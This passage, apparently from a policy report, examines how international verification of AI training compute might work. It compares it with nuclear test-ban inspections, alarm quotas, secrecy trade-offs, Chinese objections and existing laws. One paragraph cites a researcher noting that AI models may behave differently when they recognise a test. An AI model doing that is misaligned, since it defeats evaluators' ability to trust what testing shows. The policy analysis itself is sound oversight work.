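According to the article, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about how to conduct the inspections, so a compromise on five inspections might not have been enough. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that would have required these inspections.

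The same quotas would cover only a small share of alarms at data centres. Suppose a verifier monitors 100 sites, gets 37 false alarms a year and can settle them only by visiting. Three visits would cover about 8% of the alarms and seven about 19%. An agreement with a similar quota would work only if records and re-execution had already explained most of the alarms.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has separate sections for the monitoring system, for consultation and clarification, and for on-site inspections, as the text published by the treaty's organisation shows (CTBTO, 2022). A request for an inspection goes to an Executive Council, which must approve it before inspectors can go. *Article IV*, an official analysis of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a regime that, as a whole, should detect explosions anywhere and help resolve ambiguous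 events.

The sensors have improved a great deal since 1963, and Open Nuclear Network (2024) judges that they can reliably detect all but the smallest test explosions in any environment. The treaty still provides for inspections, because a strong signal from a particular place may not be enough to convince a sceptical council that a state has violated the treaty. But the treaty has not entered into force, so inspectors have only been able to practise.

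States should try to clarify a suspicious event among themselves before requesting an inspection, but FAS notes that the treaty doesn't require it, so a suspected state can't delay a visit with endless consultations. Open Nuclear Network finds that the consultation mechanism has received far less attention than sensors and inspections. For a verifier of AI compute that can't order visits, consultation would be the most important of the three. It would need rules on how quickly the operator must reply, which records the operator must open, and what happens if the operator doesn't comply.

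### Where the test-ban comparison fails

Seismic waves cross borders, so a state can't stop its neighbours from recording an explosion. A power meter, however, has to be on the operator's own cable, and an operator that leaves the agreement can disconnect it. Satellites are the nearest equivalent to a foreign seismometer, but they can't show whether a data centre's chips are training.

An underground explosion also leaves physical traces that inspectors may still find when they arrive, whereas a training run need not leave any on the chips that carried it out. If the operator has no committed records from the time of the alarm, even an inspector with full access might be too late to find evidence of the run.

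The line between permitted and prohibited activity is also less clear. The 1996 treaty bans every nuclear explosion, whereas most proposed AI limits restrict only the largest training runs. War on the Rocks uses a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to illustrate this. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain valuable commercial processes. Data centres fall between the two, because outsiders can see the large ones but the same chips can serve customers and military programmes.

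The political bargain may also be weaker than it was for nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, because both sides had accepted that each could destroy the other. If the country that wins the AI race gains a lasting monopoly, the leader has little reason to let a rival monitor its work. War on the Rocks considers a more modest agreement between the United States and China, in which each would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Both would continue developing AI, and each would gain only warning of what the other was doing. Even this agreement depends on both sides expecting that a small lead won't last.

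In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers arms-control inspection only a limited guide because AI models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. These problems affect tests of a model's abilities more than measurements of power, but an alarm about compute may well lead to questions about the model.

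### What would the verifier learn besides compliance?

Each response to an alarm gives the verifier more information, some of it unrelated to the suspected violation. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work War on the Rocks draws on, argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying may also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when permitted and prohibited work share a building and observation from outside isn't enough to check compliance.

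To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, how they are connected, their utilisation and their network traffic. From the answers, it could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites are used for national-security work. Companies would worry that rivals could learn how they organise training.

Remote sensors and automated analysis can reduce the exposure, and optimists expect them to replace many intrusive visits. War on the Rocks accepts this but points out that better analysis also extracts more information from data that looks harmless. A series of summaries may show how often a laboratory runs experiments and, when combined with hiring records and satellite images, when a new model is due. The monitored state also has to consider what future software could infer from data the verifier has stored.

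The article argues that these problems make each other worse. Measures that protect secrets leave more uncertainty about compliance, domestic opponents of an agreement use that uncertainty to demand closer monitoring, and closer monitoring exposes more secrets. This is a plausible account of what happened with nuclear tests, but there is no AI agreement yet to check it against.

The proposed remedy is "filterability". A monitoring channel should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. According to War on the Rocks, it is conjecture whether compute monitoring can do this against a capable state.

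The optical splitters in the traffic recorder let the operator check what the verifier collected. It is harder to show what the verifier kept, because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file. The safest approach is to send out as little as possible, such as a hash or the result of a check. But if a meter sends out only "alarm" or "no alarm", both sides have to trust the device that decides.

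The rules for alarms need similar protection. A verifier that could lower its threshold at will could create a pretext for asking about any site. To prevent this, the two sides could fix the threshold in advance and both receive the readings, so that the operator could calculate the same score. But the operator would then know exactly how close it was to an alarm, which would make evasion easier.

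Visits can also be narrower. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring, without needing to know what the chips were computing. IAEA inspectors do learn secrets, but the model agreement in FAS's archive legally obliges the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and lets it share details only with its board and with staff who need them. Rival states may not consider such a promise sufficient for their most valuable AI models.

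*AI needs trust*, a commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute, warns that a verifier country with leading AI companies might be lenient with its own or use an inspection to spy on others. It proposes Australia as the verifier, which has no frontier models and already hosts 21 of the test-ban treaty's monitoring facilities, but concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

### What do Chinese researchers object to?

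Dong objects to current AI safety governance mainly because American institutions write the standards for American products and decide who gets access. In Dong's view, access depends more on political alliances than on safety records, and terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it catching up. A limit on training compute could easily look like such a measure, especially if the United States already had the more capable models when the limit took effect.

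Dong still supports verification and argues that the two countries should build the technical means of checking each other without waiting for trust. Dong favours records that reveal tampering and cryptographic proofs that disclose nothing about a model's weights or data, and wants the checks to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. American researchers set similar conditions, but Dong writes mainly about how models behave and doesn't discuss how to rule out hidden training.

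Shih, Song and colleagues look for common ground in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026). They discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, and describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They consider joint research important so that both sides trust the methods, which vary in maturity. They also say that acceptable arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of governments and companies. The response to an alarm would be a useful subject for joint research, because two teams could rehearse it on a harmless workload without exposing a real model.

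### What access do outsiders have now?

None of the main laws and commitments gives an outside party the right to put a meter on a data centre or to demand an explanation for an alarm:

| Arrangement | Status | Outside access | Does it cover the use of chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Only through the developer's figures for training |
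| California's 2025 law | Binding | Published safety framework and incident reports | Only as a threshold that the developer counts |
| White House accord | Voluntary | External auditor chosen by the company | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Continuing access during training | Possibly, depending on the terms |
| China's rules on public AI services | Binding | Regulator can inspect training data and algorithms | Not directly |

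The European powers are the strongest of these. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act allow the Commission to request information about a general-purpose model and to evaluate it through its interface, source code or other technical means. The Commission has also been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers must document the computation used for training, so the Commission can ask how they arrived at the figure. But neither article provides for sensors or entry to a data centre, and a developer that trains a model in secret won't have submitted documents about it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that European, American and Chinese rules all include self-reporting, and that this doesn't replace outside verification.

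In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin find no US federal law that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states require incident reports. California's law also makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. They add that the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. The US agency would need much more to investigate alarms at 100 sites.

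The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for audits. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor would check whether the company's safeguards work, but no layer covers how much compute the company uses or what it uses it for. There is no common auditor or method. A former official writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the companies state only what they "believe" they "should" do. The official used to negotiate national-security agreements with companies. By law, those agreements had to be verifiable and enforceable, and the official would have struck out both words.

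Embedded evaluators might get closer to the compute. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. An outside evaluator would have an employee's access while a model is in development, including access to the training process. Anthropic has committed to this, and OpenAI has promised to match it. Such an evaluator could compare job logs with a power reading and question the engineers on the same day, which no sensor can do. But the arrangement is voluntary, so the company can end it, and an evaluator who sees only the declared projects may not know about a separate cluster.

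Zhao contrasts this with China, where regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public. These rules don't give an independent evaluator a continuing presence inside the company, and because they apply only to public services, they may not cover a model that a state trains for its own use.

Auditors could extend any of these arrangements to compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits examine whole organisations, including models that companies use only internally, and proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to make clear what auditors can and can't conclude. An audit that covered only declared training would support a much weaker conclusion than one that also ruled out hidden training.

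The closest thing to a consultation mechanism between governments is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Analysts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into another country's systems. Both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report such events to them. If the channel works, they could later use it to ask about an unexplained power reading, but they would also have to agree on who takes the reading and which records the other side must open in reply.
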